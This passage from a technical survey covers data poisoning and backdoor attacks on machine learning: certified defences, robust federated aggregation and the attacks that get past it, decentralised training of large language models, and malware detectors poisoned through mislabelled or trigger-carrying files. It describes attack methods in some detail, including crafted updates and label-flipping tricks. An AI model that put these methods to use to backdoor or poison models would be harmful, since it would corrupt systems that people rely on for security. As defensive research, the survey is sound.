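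A certificate also fails when an attacker does something the proof doesn't cover. The label-only version of DPA learns features from all the images, so a single poisoned image can affect every model. The problem is less obvious in ordinary DPA. Levine and Feizi adapted existing training code that scaled images using averages over the whole training set. One poisoned sample could then have slightly altered every model, and the proof would not have applied, so they calculated the averages within each part instead. A trainer who chooses a malware detector's input features by looking at the whole dataset introduces the same flaw. All the proofs also assume that the code ran as written, and those for bagging and smoothing need random numbers that malware has not tampered with.

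Finally, a valid proof may be too weak to be useful. The limits from Abstract Gradient Training can grow until they include models that give every possible answer, and the differential privacy guarantee in the previous section ended at seven samples. A certificate can also protect a wrong answer. If 160 of 250 models label a malicious program harmless because each had too little data to learn from, DPA certifies that label just as it would a correct one.

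### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The small budgets in this section might reflect a weakness of the methods or a limit on any method. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) argue for a limit in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learning method can classify an input $x_0$ correctly with a fixed, high probability. They conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned samples in a training set of $N$. More precisely, for every learning method there is an attack that reduces the chance of a correct answer to that of a random guess, and the expected number of changes it makes is at most a constant times $N/n$.

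Intuitively, a learner needs $n$ samples to learn the task. If $N/n$ of the $N$ training samples are poisoned, a random selection of $n$ contains one poisoned sample on average, so the learner can't rely on the selection being clean.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in three idealised settings. The first is pure memorisation, where the label of one input gives no information about the label of any other. With 1,000 possible inputs, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 samples before it is likely to have seen a particular input $x_0$. In a training set of 50,000, $x_0$ appears about 50 times. An attacker who relabels those 50 samples erases all the evidence of its correct label, so no training method can recover that label. In the second setting, the learner can already group the inputs perfectly and only has to match groups to labels. In the third, each class forms a round Gaussian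 cloud.

They also give a more general argument. Suppose the data could come from either of two distributions, $U$ and $V$, in which $x_0$ has different correct labels. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between them. A learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ samples to tell $U$ from $V$. An attacker can make $N$ samples from $U$ look exactly like samples from $V$ by changing $\delta N$ of them on average. So when $\delta$ is smaller, the learner needs more clean samples and the attacker can change a smaller fraction of them.

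If the conjecture holds, collecting more data raises the number of poisoned samples that a defence can tolerate but not their share, which stays at around $1/n$. Inputs that depend on rare samples are the most exposed. Suppose 20 of a detector's 200,000 training files come from a new malware family that resembles nothing else. A trainer would have to collect about 10,000 files to expect one from this family, so no defence could tolerate more than about 20 poisoned files targeting it.

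DPA comes within a constant factor of the conjectured limit. If each part holds the $n$ samples that the best learner needs, there are $N/n$ parts, and the certificate is a fixed fraction of $N/n$. A stronger defence therefore depends on finding models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's models with better data augmentation. On CIFAR-10 the models needed only half as much data for the same accuracy, so the trainer could use twice as many parts, and the certificates roughly doubled. On traffic signs the certificates more than tripled. The label-only version of DPA follows the same pattern, because learning features from unlabelled images lets each model train with only 50 labels.

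One apparent counterexample to the conjecture is that certified defences based on nearest neighbours tolerate far more poison than DPA on CIFAR-10 when the trainer can accept low accuracy. These defences compare images by hand-designed features, which already encode some knowledge of what matters in a picture. When Wang and colleagues gave the same features to DPA's models, DPA's certificates rose to a similar level, which supports the conjecture.

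The conjecture remains unproven for neural networks on real data. It allows for a constant factor, so a defence that tolerated 90 changes where DPA tolerates 9 would be a great improvement without contradicting it. It also assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete samples as well as insert them, but someone who only submits files cannot delete samples.

A trainer can still use the idea to estimate in advance how much a vote could certify, by training one model on a small fraction of the data and measuring how much accuracy it loses. On the shrunken ImageNet, Wang and Feizi's models trained on a third of the images, with somewhat narrower networks, were 32.9% accurate, compared with 52.5% for the full model. If a task needs most of its data to reach full accuracy, $n$ is close to $N$, and a vote can certify almost no protection at that accuracy.

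## Combining updates from machines that may be infected

A trainer who holds all the data can filter it or split it into parts. In federated learning the data stays on phones, or inside banks and hospitals. Each round, the server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to a selection $S_t$ of participants. Participant $i$ trains on its own $n_i$ samples, arrives at parameters $\theta_i$ and returns the difference $u_i = \theta_i - \theta_t$. The server then adds the weighted average of these differences to the model:

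$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j} \, u_i$$

Distributed training within one company works in much the same way, except that the machines split a common dataset, so their updates are more alike.

Malware that controls the training software on a phone can skip the training and send any numbers, since the server has no data to check them against. This gives the attacker more power than poisoned data would. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the function $\max(x, y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. Malware can write 50 into the update, a gradient that no poisoned sample could produce for this function.

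Plain averaging lets one such participant take over the model. Late in training the honest updates are close to zero, so an attacker who scales up a single update enough to cancel the averaging can replace the global model with one of the attacker's choice. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule that combines updates linearly tolerates even one hostile participant. ("Byzantine" is the research term for a participant that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault.)

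### Two infected participants among eleven

Suppose the model has one parameter and nine honest participants send 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4. Their mean and median are both 1.0. Two infected participants then join and both send 100, which raises the mean to 209/11 = 19 but the median only to 1.1.

If both send 0.6 instead, the median falls to 0.9. Whatever the two participants send, they cannot move the median by more than 0.1 in either direction. The server could discard an update of 100 as absurd, but an update of 0.6 would not stand out, because one of the honest participants sent the same value.

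The attacker can repeat this small pull every round. Near the parameter's best value, honest updates average zero, and if they are still as spread out as before, the infected pair pulls the parameter down by 0.1 per round. The parameter settles below its best value, where the honest updates average +0.1 and cancel the pull. In a large network, the attacker can displace millions of parameters this way at once.

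### The main rules

Let $n$ be the number of participants in a round and $q$ the largest number that may be infected.

- The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter $k$ separately and sets $\hat u_k = \operatorname{median}(u_{1,k}, \dots, u_{n,k})$. It tolerates any $q$ below $n/2$.
- For the trimmed mean, the server drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, so $\hat u_k = \frac{1}{n-2b} \sum_{i \in U_k} u_{i,k}$, where $U_k$ is the set of participants left. This requires $q \le b < n/2$, so the server has to guess $q$ in advance.
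- Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps one whole update and discards the others. It picks the $u_i$ with the smallest $\sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$, where $N_i$ contains the $n-q-2$ updates nearest to $u_i$. Its guarantee requires $q < (n-2)/2$. Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raises its limit to $n/2$ with a small change.
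- Norm clipping shortens long updates and then averages, $\hat u = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i u_i \min(1, \tau / \lVert u_i \rVert)$, as DP-SGD does with the gradients of single samples. Its tolerated share has no established proof.

The table applies each rule to the eleven participants, with $b = 2$ and $\tau = 1.5$.

| Rule | Both send 100 | Both send 0.6 | Both send −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
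| Median | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Krum | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (tie) | 0.8 | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (tie) |
| Norm clipping | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.55 |

Krum does worst against the inconspicuous attack, because the two infected updates and the honest 0.6 form a tight group and Krum picks an update from it. The plain mean does better than Krum or the median against this attack. Clipping stops the absurd update but lets through a moderate one with the wrong sign, so it protects well only when few participants are infected.

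For the trimmed mean, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves an error on the order of $\alpha/\sqrt{h} + 1/\sqrt{nh}$, where $\alpha$ is the infected share, $n$ is the number of participants, and $h$ is the number of samples each participant has. Adding participants shrinks the second term but not the first, so it helps against an attacker only if it lowers the infected share.

Many of these rules are unusable under secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Taking a median, for example, requires the individual updates. Phones can clip their own updates before encrypting them, but an infected phone can skip that step unless the protocol makes it prove the update's length.

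### Honest participants with unusual data

The median and Krum work well when honest updates resemble one another. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) show in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that both rules can fail when honest updates differ. If half of the participants send +1 and the other half send −1, the right answer is about 0, but both rules return +1 or −1, discarding half the participants' data even though nobody is attacking.

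They also designed an attack called mimic for this situation. Every infected participant copies the update of one honest participant, which gives that participant's data too much weight. No filter can pick out the copies as abnormal, since the original is an honest update.

Their remedy combines momentum with bucketing:

1. Each participant keeps a running average of its gradients, $m_i^t = \beta m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_i^t$, and sends that instead of the latest gradient. With $\beta = 0.9$ it covers roughly the last ten gradients, which removes much of the random noise that an attacker could hide in.
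2. The server shuffles the participants, puts them into buckets of $s$ and averages each bucket, $y_j = \frac{1}{s} \sum_{i \in B_j} m_i^t$.
3. The server applies the median, Krum or another rule to the bucket averages.

With buckets of two, about half of the buckets in the +1 and −1 example average 0, so the median is now 0. But one infected participant corrupts the average of its whole bucket, so with buckets of $s$ participants, the hostile share of buckets can be up to $s$ times the infected share of participants. The proofs allow less than a quarter of the buckets to be hostile for Krum and less than half for the median. With buckets of two, they therefore allow less than an eighth of the participants to be infected for Krum and less than a quarter for the median.

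The next table shows accuracy at recognising handwritten digits when participants hold different digits. In the test without an attack, some digits were also much rarer than others. In the mimic test, 5 of 25 participants were infected. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centred clipping limits how far each update can be from a prior guess of the average.

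| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets of two | Mimic | Mimic, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Karimireddy and colleagues recommend centred clipping for practical use, although its guarantee holds only if at most 10% of participants are infected, and the server has to choose the clipping radius.

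Even with bucketing, the server cannot tell whether an odd update comes from an attacker or from an honest participant with rare data. Karimireddy and colleagues derive a lower bound from this ambiguity. If a share $\delta$ of participants is hostile and the honest gradients have a variance of $\zeta^2$ around their average, then any training algorithm, however many rounds it runs, can end up at a point where the squared gradient is still on the order of $\delta\zeta^2$.

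The bound has an exception for models large enough to fit every honest participant's data at once. As such a model trains, the honest gradients all shrink towards zero, so a hostile update stands out more. This result concerns the model's overall accuracy, which a backdoor can leave intact, and Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as an open problem.

### Attacks designed against the rules

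The early rules were based on the assumption that an attacker must send extreme values to do harm. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that uses values inside the normal spread instead. The attacker estimates the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each parameter from the infected machines alone, then has all of them send $\mu_k + z\sigma_k$. The value of $z$ depends on how many honest machines are likely to send values further from the mean. With 24 infected machines among 50, the attacker needs two honest machines beyond the chosen value to form a majority, and the normal distribution gives a $z$ of about 1.75.

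The tests used a small CIFAR-10 network that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The accuracy losses in the table are relative to that figure, with 20% of 51 machines infected and $z = 1$. In the backdoor test, 12 of the 51 machines planted a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of the image. Bulyan, one of the rules tested, selects updates with Krum and then applies a trimmed mean. It tolerates up to $(n-3)/4$ infected machines out of $n$.

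| Rule | Loss of accuracy from disruption | Backdoor success | Clean accuracy with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

Averaging did best, as it did in the example when both infected participants sent 0.6, because the honest majority dilutes a small shift. But it still isn't safe, since a stronger version of the backdoor succeeded every time against averaging on handwritten digits. Baruch and colleagues also note that an attacker could have one machine send huge values in case the server uses no defence.

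Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, framed the attack as an optimisation problem that includes the server's rule for combining updates. Each round, the attacker estimates which way every parameter would move without an attack and looks for updates that push the combined result as far as possible the other way. Against the median and trimmed mean, the infected devices send values just outside the range that honest devices are likely to send. The table shows how error rates rose when 20 of 100 devices were infected and the attacker knew only the data on those 20.

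| Dataset | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 11% → 75% | 6% → 14% | 6% → 28% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16% → 90% | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| CH-MNIST (tissue samples) | 29% → 73% | 17% → 69% | 17% → 57% |

Random updates barely changed the error in most of these tests, so a defence tested only against them would have looked sound. The attack began to work when more than about 10% to 15% of the devices were infected. It generally did more harm when the devices' data differed more, because updates from uninfected devices then varied more and malicious ones were harder to spot. Fang and colleagues also tried removing updates that raised the loss on a validation set held by the server. This worked against the attack on the trimmed mean but not against the one on Krum.

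In 2021 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made the search for a harmful update more thorough. Their attacker starts from the average $\bar u$ of the honest updates available, picks a harmful direction $\omega$ to suit the dataset, and sends $\bar u + \gamma\omega$ with the largest $\gamma$ that still gets past the server's rule. The attack of Fang and colleagues was weaker because it used a fixed direction and a smaller $\gamma$.

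### Backdoors on rare inputs

These attacks mostly aim to ruin the whole model, and they need many infected devices. A backdoor needs fewer if it targets inputs that honest participants rarely have. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) taught a CIFAR-10 model to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no such photographs, so no honest update corrects the mistake. When the researchers gave honest participants half of these photographs, correctly labelled, the backdoor grew weaker but still worked fairly well.

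The infected participants mix the mislabelled photographs with ordinary data so the model stays accurate on other inputs. In the stronger version of the attack, malware also changes the training procedure so the update stays within the length the server allows. Across five tasks, including word prediction and sentiment analysis, the backdoor worked when 0.5% to 1% of participants were hostile.

With careful tuning, the stronger version of the attack got past norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and a small amount of added noise. Krum sometimes helped the attacker by discarding every honest update and keeping the backdoored one. In the weaker version, the attacker changed the data but not the training software. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped this version on the image task, but norm clipping and the geometric median did not.

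Krum succeeded there, but it also excluded honest participants. Wang and colleagues gave ten of them Southwest photographs with correct labels, and Krum never selected an update from any of the ten. Multi-Krum selected their updates only when several of the ten took part in the same round. Adding more noise suppressed the backdoor but lowered accuracy on aeroplanes, most of all on Southwest planes.

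Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why limiting the length of updates may not suffice. Suppose that small changes to some inputs, of size at most $\varepsilon$, already fool the model. Under mild conditions, someone can then build a backdoor for a set $E$ of inputs by changing one layer's weights $W$ by no more than

$$\lVert W - W' \rVert \le \varepsilon \, \frac{\sqrt{|E|}}{\rho}$$

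where $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of that layer's activations on the clean and backdoor inputs. Ordinary neural networks are easy to fool with small changes, so a backdoor can be close to the honest model. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, without showing that an attacker can reach them through the server's rule.

### How many devices can malware infect?

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has around a billion installations, so an attacker who wanted to control a quarter of the devices running it would need about 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, consider such shares unrealistic. They argue that an attacker can control the training software on at most about 0.01% of devices (100,000 phones for Gboard), or poison the data on about 0.1% (a million phones).

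At these shares of infected devices, averaging was more robust than earlier work had suggested. False updates from 0.01% of devices lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, Shejwalkar and colleagues report a loss of ten points in their introduction and about two in their results. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point. They conclude that clipping is enough for production systems and needs a fraction of the computation of Krum, which has to compare every pair of updates.

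The result for averaging depends on their choice to record the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. They acknowledge that a single false update prevents all further learning, so the model can improve only until the first infected device is selected. Their experiments used 25 to 50 devices per round. With 50 devices and an infected share of 0.01%, only one round in 200 includes an infected device. Production systems may select as many as 5,000 devices per round, and at the same infected share, about 39% of rounds would include an infected one. A server that tests every round's model and keeps the best would still have a usable model, but could not keep improving it.

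This objection does not apply to clipping. A round of 5,000 devices includes an average of 0.5 infected devices, and with clipping each one can move the model by at most $\tau/5{,}000$.

The assumed shares are based mainly on the cost of an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone costs about $25, so buying 100,000 would cost $2.5 million. The attacker could also rent a botnet, a network of infected devices under remote control, or compromise a popular app or software component. The attacker would then have to evade antivirus software and Google's checks on devices, and keep the malicious code compatible with each new version of the target app. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that someone with that much access could earn more from bank fraud, ransomware or stolen passwords. The LiteLLM attacker of October 2026 made a similar choice.

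A botnet weakens the cost argument, because malware that spreads by itself adds phones at almost no extra cost. If an attacker controls a million phones that all take part in training, they make up 0.1% of a system of a billion devices, ten times the assumed limit for false updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested that share over 5,000 rounds. Models trained with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and those trained with clipping lost less than 5%. In a system of ten million devices, the same botnet would control 10%, which is about where the attacks of Fang and colleagues begin to work. Malware that exploits a flaw in one model of camera or router could infect an even larger share of a system that uses only that model. The botnet's share of the system matters more than the cost of each phone, so the reassuring result holds for the largest systems but cannot be assumed for small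 ones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, and they assumed that the service keeps out fake accounts. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, whose backdoors left accuracy intact. A million phones in a system of a billion would be 0.1%, which is below the 0.5% at which those backdoors worked. But Wang and colleagues found that attacking less often only slowed the backdoor down. Their experiments had at most 100 participants per round, so they don't show whether a backdoor would survive dilution among thousands of honest updates.

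Federated learning among organisations, such as banks or hospitals, involves at most about a hundred participants. In a group of 20, one infected member is 5% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss false updates in this setting because an attacker would have to stay inside a professionally run network for a long time. They also say that large data breaches steal information without changing the infrastructure. The LiteLLM case is a counterexample to this second claim, since the attacker used a stolen credential to rewrite the project's release workflow. Malware at the organisation that runs the central server would not need to get past the aggregation rule.

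### Language models trained by machines that do not trust each other

Training a large language model normally requires a data centre, but several groups now train such models over the internet on computers that belong to different people. Some of these runs accept unvetted participants. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters trained from scratch in this way, in what it calls the largest collaborative run of its kind to date. Each participant trains on its own for a while and then sends an update compressed more than 146-fold. After further training, the model performed about as well as similar chat models. This shows that open participation can produce a working model, but it does not replace a test in which some participants attack the training.

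Each participant in that run needs eight Nvidia B200 processors. This requirement excludes botnets of phones, but it also makes each participant a larger share of the run. In a hypothetical run with 20 such participants, malware on one of them would control 5% of the updates. Malicious AI packages can also reach this kind of machine.

In *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested attacks while fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters among parties that do not trust each other. They replaced the central server with a blockchain protocol that gives participants financial incentives. The researchers, who developed the system themselves, report that it reduced the success rate of attacks by 68%, which still leaves about a third of the original rate.

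Some systems use pipeline training, which splits the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. The median and Krum need many versions of the same update to compare, but a stage of the pipeline may have only one machine, or a few working on different data. An infected machine can also corrupt the intermediate results. *Go With The Flow* (2025), which presents a pipeline that keeps working when machines crash, notes that random intermediate results could stop the model from learning. It leaves hostile machines to future work and calls research on training large language models with them "non-existent".

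That is no longer quite true, because *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes integrity checks for each stage of a pipeline. But the older systems also tolerate crashes without defending against attacks. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), which reviews decentralised training, notes that an early design called Learning@Home handles failed machines but not hostile ones. It adds that nobody has demonstrated Learning@Home on models above 257 million parameters, and mentions a public pipeline run with 7.5 billion.

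Removing the central server makes robust aggregation harder too. According to *Giskard* (2026), participants in existing designs exchange updates with all the others or with a committee, so each participant's communication grows at least in proportion to the number of participants. Participants who want to keep their data private can add noise to their updates before sending them. Robust aggregation rules work less well on noisy updates, because honest updates vary more and malicious ones are harder to detect. Theoretical results show that there is a limit to how much privacy, robustness and accuracy a system can have at once.

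## Malware detectors trained on files that attackers submit

Makers of malware detectors have to retrain them regularly, because both malware and ordinary software keep changing. Many of the new training files come from strangers. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, describe how such a file reaches a detector:

1. A user, who may be an attacker, submits the file to a platform that collects suspicious programs.
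2. The platform runs the file through a pool of antivirus engines and records their verdicts.
3. A security company acquires the file and uses the verdicts as its label.
4. The company adds a smaller set of files that it has vetted itself, extracts features from every file and trains the detector.

A good detector needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Vetting a file properly takes a specialist, so nobody checks them all by hand. Harmless files are especially hard to collect because the detector has to recognise custom programs and many versions of popular ones.

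Attackers control the contents of the files they submit, but antivirus engines assign the labels. Some attacks hide a trigger in harmless programs that the engines label correctly. Others trick the engines into assigning the wrong label.

### Triggers in harmless programs

In the backdoor attack by Severi and colleagues, the attacker submits harmless programs that contain the trigger. To find a trigger that detectors learn easily, the researchers estimated how much each feature contributes to a detector's decisions.

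In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) later ran this attack on 60,000 files from EMBER, a public dataset of features from Windows programs. The detector was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. The attack success rate was 25% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 59% at 2% and 99% at 4%, which is about 2,400 files. The success rates count only malware that a detector trained on clean data would have caught, so they need no correction for a baseline.

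A trigger that works for any malware leaves a noticeable trace in the model. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, tested the stealthiest version of the attack against MNTD, a classifier trained to tell backdoored models from clean ones. MNTD reached a ROC AUC of 0.919, which means it would score a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 92% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection would give 1.

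Malware authors have little reason to protect other people's malware. The attack in *Jigsaw Puzzle* therefore optimises a trigger that works only in combination with patterns that one author's programs already share, so the detector should still flag other malware that carries the trigger. The researchers report that, in tests on 149,534 Android apps, the backdoor mostly protected the chosen malware and evaded MNTD and three other defences. A company that tests its detector by adding a suspected trigger to random malware could miss such a backdoor.

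A weakness of correctly labelled poison is that the detector can predict the label without using the trigger, because a harmless program already looks harmless. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get around this by first altering the harmless programs until the existing detector scores them as probable malware. The trigger then becomes the most useful clue to the harmless label. Antivirus engines still rarely mistook these programs for malware, with an average of about 0.5 engines flagging each of the 200 submitted to VirusTotal, a public scanning service.

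The tests used two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, MalConv and MalConvGCG, fine-tuned on 32,000 files, 320 of which were poisoned. On MalConv, the trigger alone succeeded 5% of the time on average over five runs, and RAMP raised this to 65% or 73%, depending on where it put the alterations. The paper's headline figure of over 90% is higher than a typical run achieved. On MalConvGCG, the average rose only from 10% to 14%. A stronger trigger from earlier research succeeded against MalConvGCG 65% of the time alone and more than 99% of the time with RAMP.

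RAMP also makes the poison harder to learn, which undermines Anti-Backdoor Learning's assumption that poison has the lowest loss. On MalConv, that defence isolated none of the 320 poisoned files. Clean accuracy fell from 98.9% to 56.0%, and attack success rose from 95.4% to 99.9%. On MalConvGCG, it isolated eight and attack success fell to 0%, but clean accuracy was only 50%. Half the test set was malware, so a detector that called every file malicious would score the same. Xin and colleagues report results for one loss threshold, so another might have done less damage.

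### Mislabelled malware and the decision threshold

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) studies malware that enters training with a harmless label. The researchers disguised malware by adding material from harmless programs, either entries from the list of functions that a program imports or whole sections of a file. They assumed that the pipeline would label these files harmless, and retrained a LightGBM detector on them.

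The table shows results on files set aside for testing. The detector gives each file a score and flags files with scores above the threshold. Recall is the share of malware it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless files it flags.

| Material added to each malware file | Poisoning rate | Recall | False positive rate | ROC AUC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.9922 | 0.597 |
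| 2 imports | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.9918 | 0.794 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 93.4% | 2.1% | 0.9927 | 0.674 |
| 2 imports, 2 sections | 5.24% | 93.5% | 2.1% | 0.9927 | 0.678 |
| 5 imports, 5 sections | 6.68% | 93.0% | 1.9% | 0.9924 | 0.701 |
| 8 imports, 8 sections | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.9922 | 0.700 |

The files with only two added imports did the most harm, although there were fewest of them. Out of 1,000 malicious files, the detector missed 140 instead of 53, but out of 1,000 harmless files, it wrongly flagged 9 instead of 32. Raising the threshold has both effects, and the threshold rose from 0.597 to 0.794. The ROC AUC barely changed, so the detector still ranked malware above harmless files about as well as before. The higher threshold therefore probably caused most of the lost recall.

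The detector's tuning may explain the rise. Dolejš and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 0.5%. If the tuning data included the poison, malware with a harmless label and a high score would have counted as a false positive, and the threshold would have had to rise to let it pass. This would also explain why the least disguised files did the most harm, since they still looked most like malware. The researchers' own explanation is that slightly altered files lie closer to the detector's decision boundary.

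If the threshold is the main problem, a company could recover much of the loss by setting it on a small set of files with trusted labels. The published figures are not enough to tell whether it is. ROC AUC averages over all thresholds, but a real detector is used only at low false positive rates, and poisoning could make detection worse at those rates without changing the average much. Comparing recall at the same false positive rate would show whether the threshold is the main problem.

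Dolejš and colleagues also tested a filter that examines files before training. It consists of three LightGBM models trained on a separate set of correctly labelled files. One uses the distribution of bytes, one uses text strings and libraries, and one uses file structure. A file enters training only if all three models agree on its label.

The filter kept 84.5% of the clean files and stopped 95.6% of the poisoned files with eight added imports and eight added sections, which are the easiest to spot. The structural model alone caught 94.2% of those poisoned files, and the other two models caught 25.0% and 18.4%. The researchers say that added imports are highly visible to the structural model, but they give no comparable removal rate for the files with two added imports, which did the most harm.

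Holding back 15.5% of clean files also creates a lot of work. Dolejš and colleagues cite an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. At that volume, the filter would set aside about 87,000 samples a day for someone to check, probably the least familiar ones.

### Making antivirus engines give the wrong label

Dolejš and colleagues assumed that the labels were wrong. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) showed how an attacker can cause this in practice. The researchers took harmless Android apps and added a small file that antivirus engines recognise as malicious. The apps never run this file, and common detectors do not examine the place where it is stored. The engines therefore label the apps as malicious, and the detector is trained on the features of ordinary apps with malicious labels.

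The researchers submitted 160 such apps to VirusTotal. VirusTotal flagged all 160 as malicious, with an average of 13 out of 62 engines detecting each one. The researchers also submitted 20,284 apps that they had repackaged without the added file, and no engine flagged any of them.

Lan and colleagues simulated the poisoning to avoid polluting real datasets. In one test, they tried to get TikTok flagged as malware. When the threshold allowed a false positive rate of 1%, five altered copies, or 0.015% of the training set, succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs against each of the five detectors tested. At a stricter rate of 0.1%, five copies never worked against two of them, but all five detectors also missed more malware.

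A second test used poisoning to try to make the detectors worse overall. With 328 mislabelled apps, or 1% of the training set, a neural network's recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 55% to 43%. The recall of a detector built from boosted decision trees fell only from 85% to 84%.

The researchers tried Deep k-NN as a defence. It removes a training sample if its label disagrees with those of its nearest neighbours. Against 100 copies of TikTok, it left attack success at 90% or more for every detector at a false positive rate of 1%. This is because the copies are one another's nearest neighbours and all have the same false label. At the stricter setting, the defence stopped the attack on one detector completely but reduced that detector's recall from 63% to 15%.

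This attack relies on detectors ignoring part of the app, and it can flip labels in only one direction. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed both limits for Windows programs. Antivirus engines often match short byte patterns, while a learned detector draws on more of the file. Changing a few bytes can therefore flip an engine's verdict while leaving the file almost the same to the detector. The researchers used this to get harmless labels for malware and malicious labels for harmless programs.

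The researchers worked with 241,070 files, eight detectors that use six kinds of features, and 13 real antivirus engines. A file counted as harmless only if all 13 engines passed it. They then chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets, and added slightly altered copies of each, with the wrong label, to the training set. The attack succeeded on a target if the trained detector misclassified the original program. The table shows the average attack success rate over the eight detectors.

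| Source of labels | 5 copies per target | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender alone | 64.6% | 79.8% | 90.6% | 94.8% | 97.9% |
| 13 engines together | 56.3% | 70.4% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 92.1% |

The paper emphasises that one hundred copies are 0.06% of the training set, but the researchers attacked all 60 targets at once, so the total poisoning rate was 3.7%. The detectors' ordinary performance hardly changed. Their average F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, was 97.43% without poison and at most 0.15 percentage points lower with it.

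Yang and colleagues got harmless programs flagged as malicious on VirusTotal, but did not get malware accepted as harmless. They submitted 30 altered harmless programs, and the average number of engines flagging them rose from 0 to 25.9. Dataset builders commonly call a file malicious if about ten engines flag it, so these programs would have been mislabelled. For 30 altered malicious programs, the average fell from 52.4 engines to 29.4, still well above that threshold. The attack that gets malware accepted has worked only against the 13 engines in the laboratory. Both attacks also depend on the victim collecting the submitted files.

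### Six defences against mislabelled copies

Yang and colleagues tested six defences with 100 copies per target. Earlier sections covered spectral signatures, loss-based filtering and Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). Sphere and slab filtering removes samples that lie too far from the centre of their class. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between a network's internal features, and SCAn tests whether a class is really a mixture of two groups. All the defences except DPA are filters, and each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of files in each class. The table shows average attack success rates.

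| Defence | Labels from Microsoft Defender | Labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.92% | 92.08% |
| Spectral signatures | 93.13% | 86.67% |
| Sphere and slab filtering | 90.42% | 86.19% |
| Beatrix | 88.75% | 83.10% |
| Loss-based filtering | 88.54% | 82.14% |
| SCAn | 92.50% | 84.29% |
| DPA, five parts | 88.88% | 86.38% |

These averages are as printed in the paper. For the six defences, they differ by 0.2 to 1.9 points from averages calculated from the paper's results for each detector, so the order of the defences means little. Individual results vary much more. Loss-based filtering cut attack success from 100% to 55% on one image-based detector, while DPA raised it from 87% to 95% on a detector that reads raw bytes.

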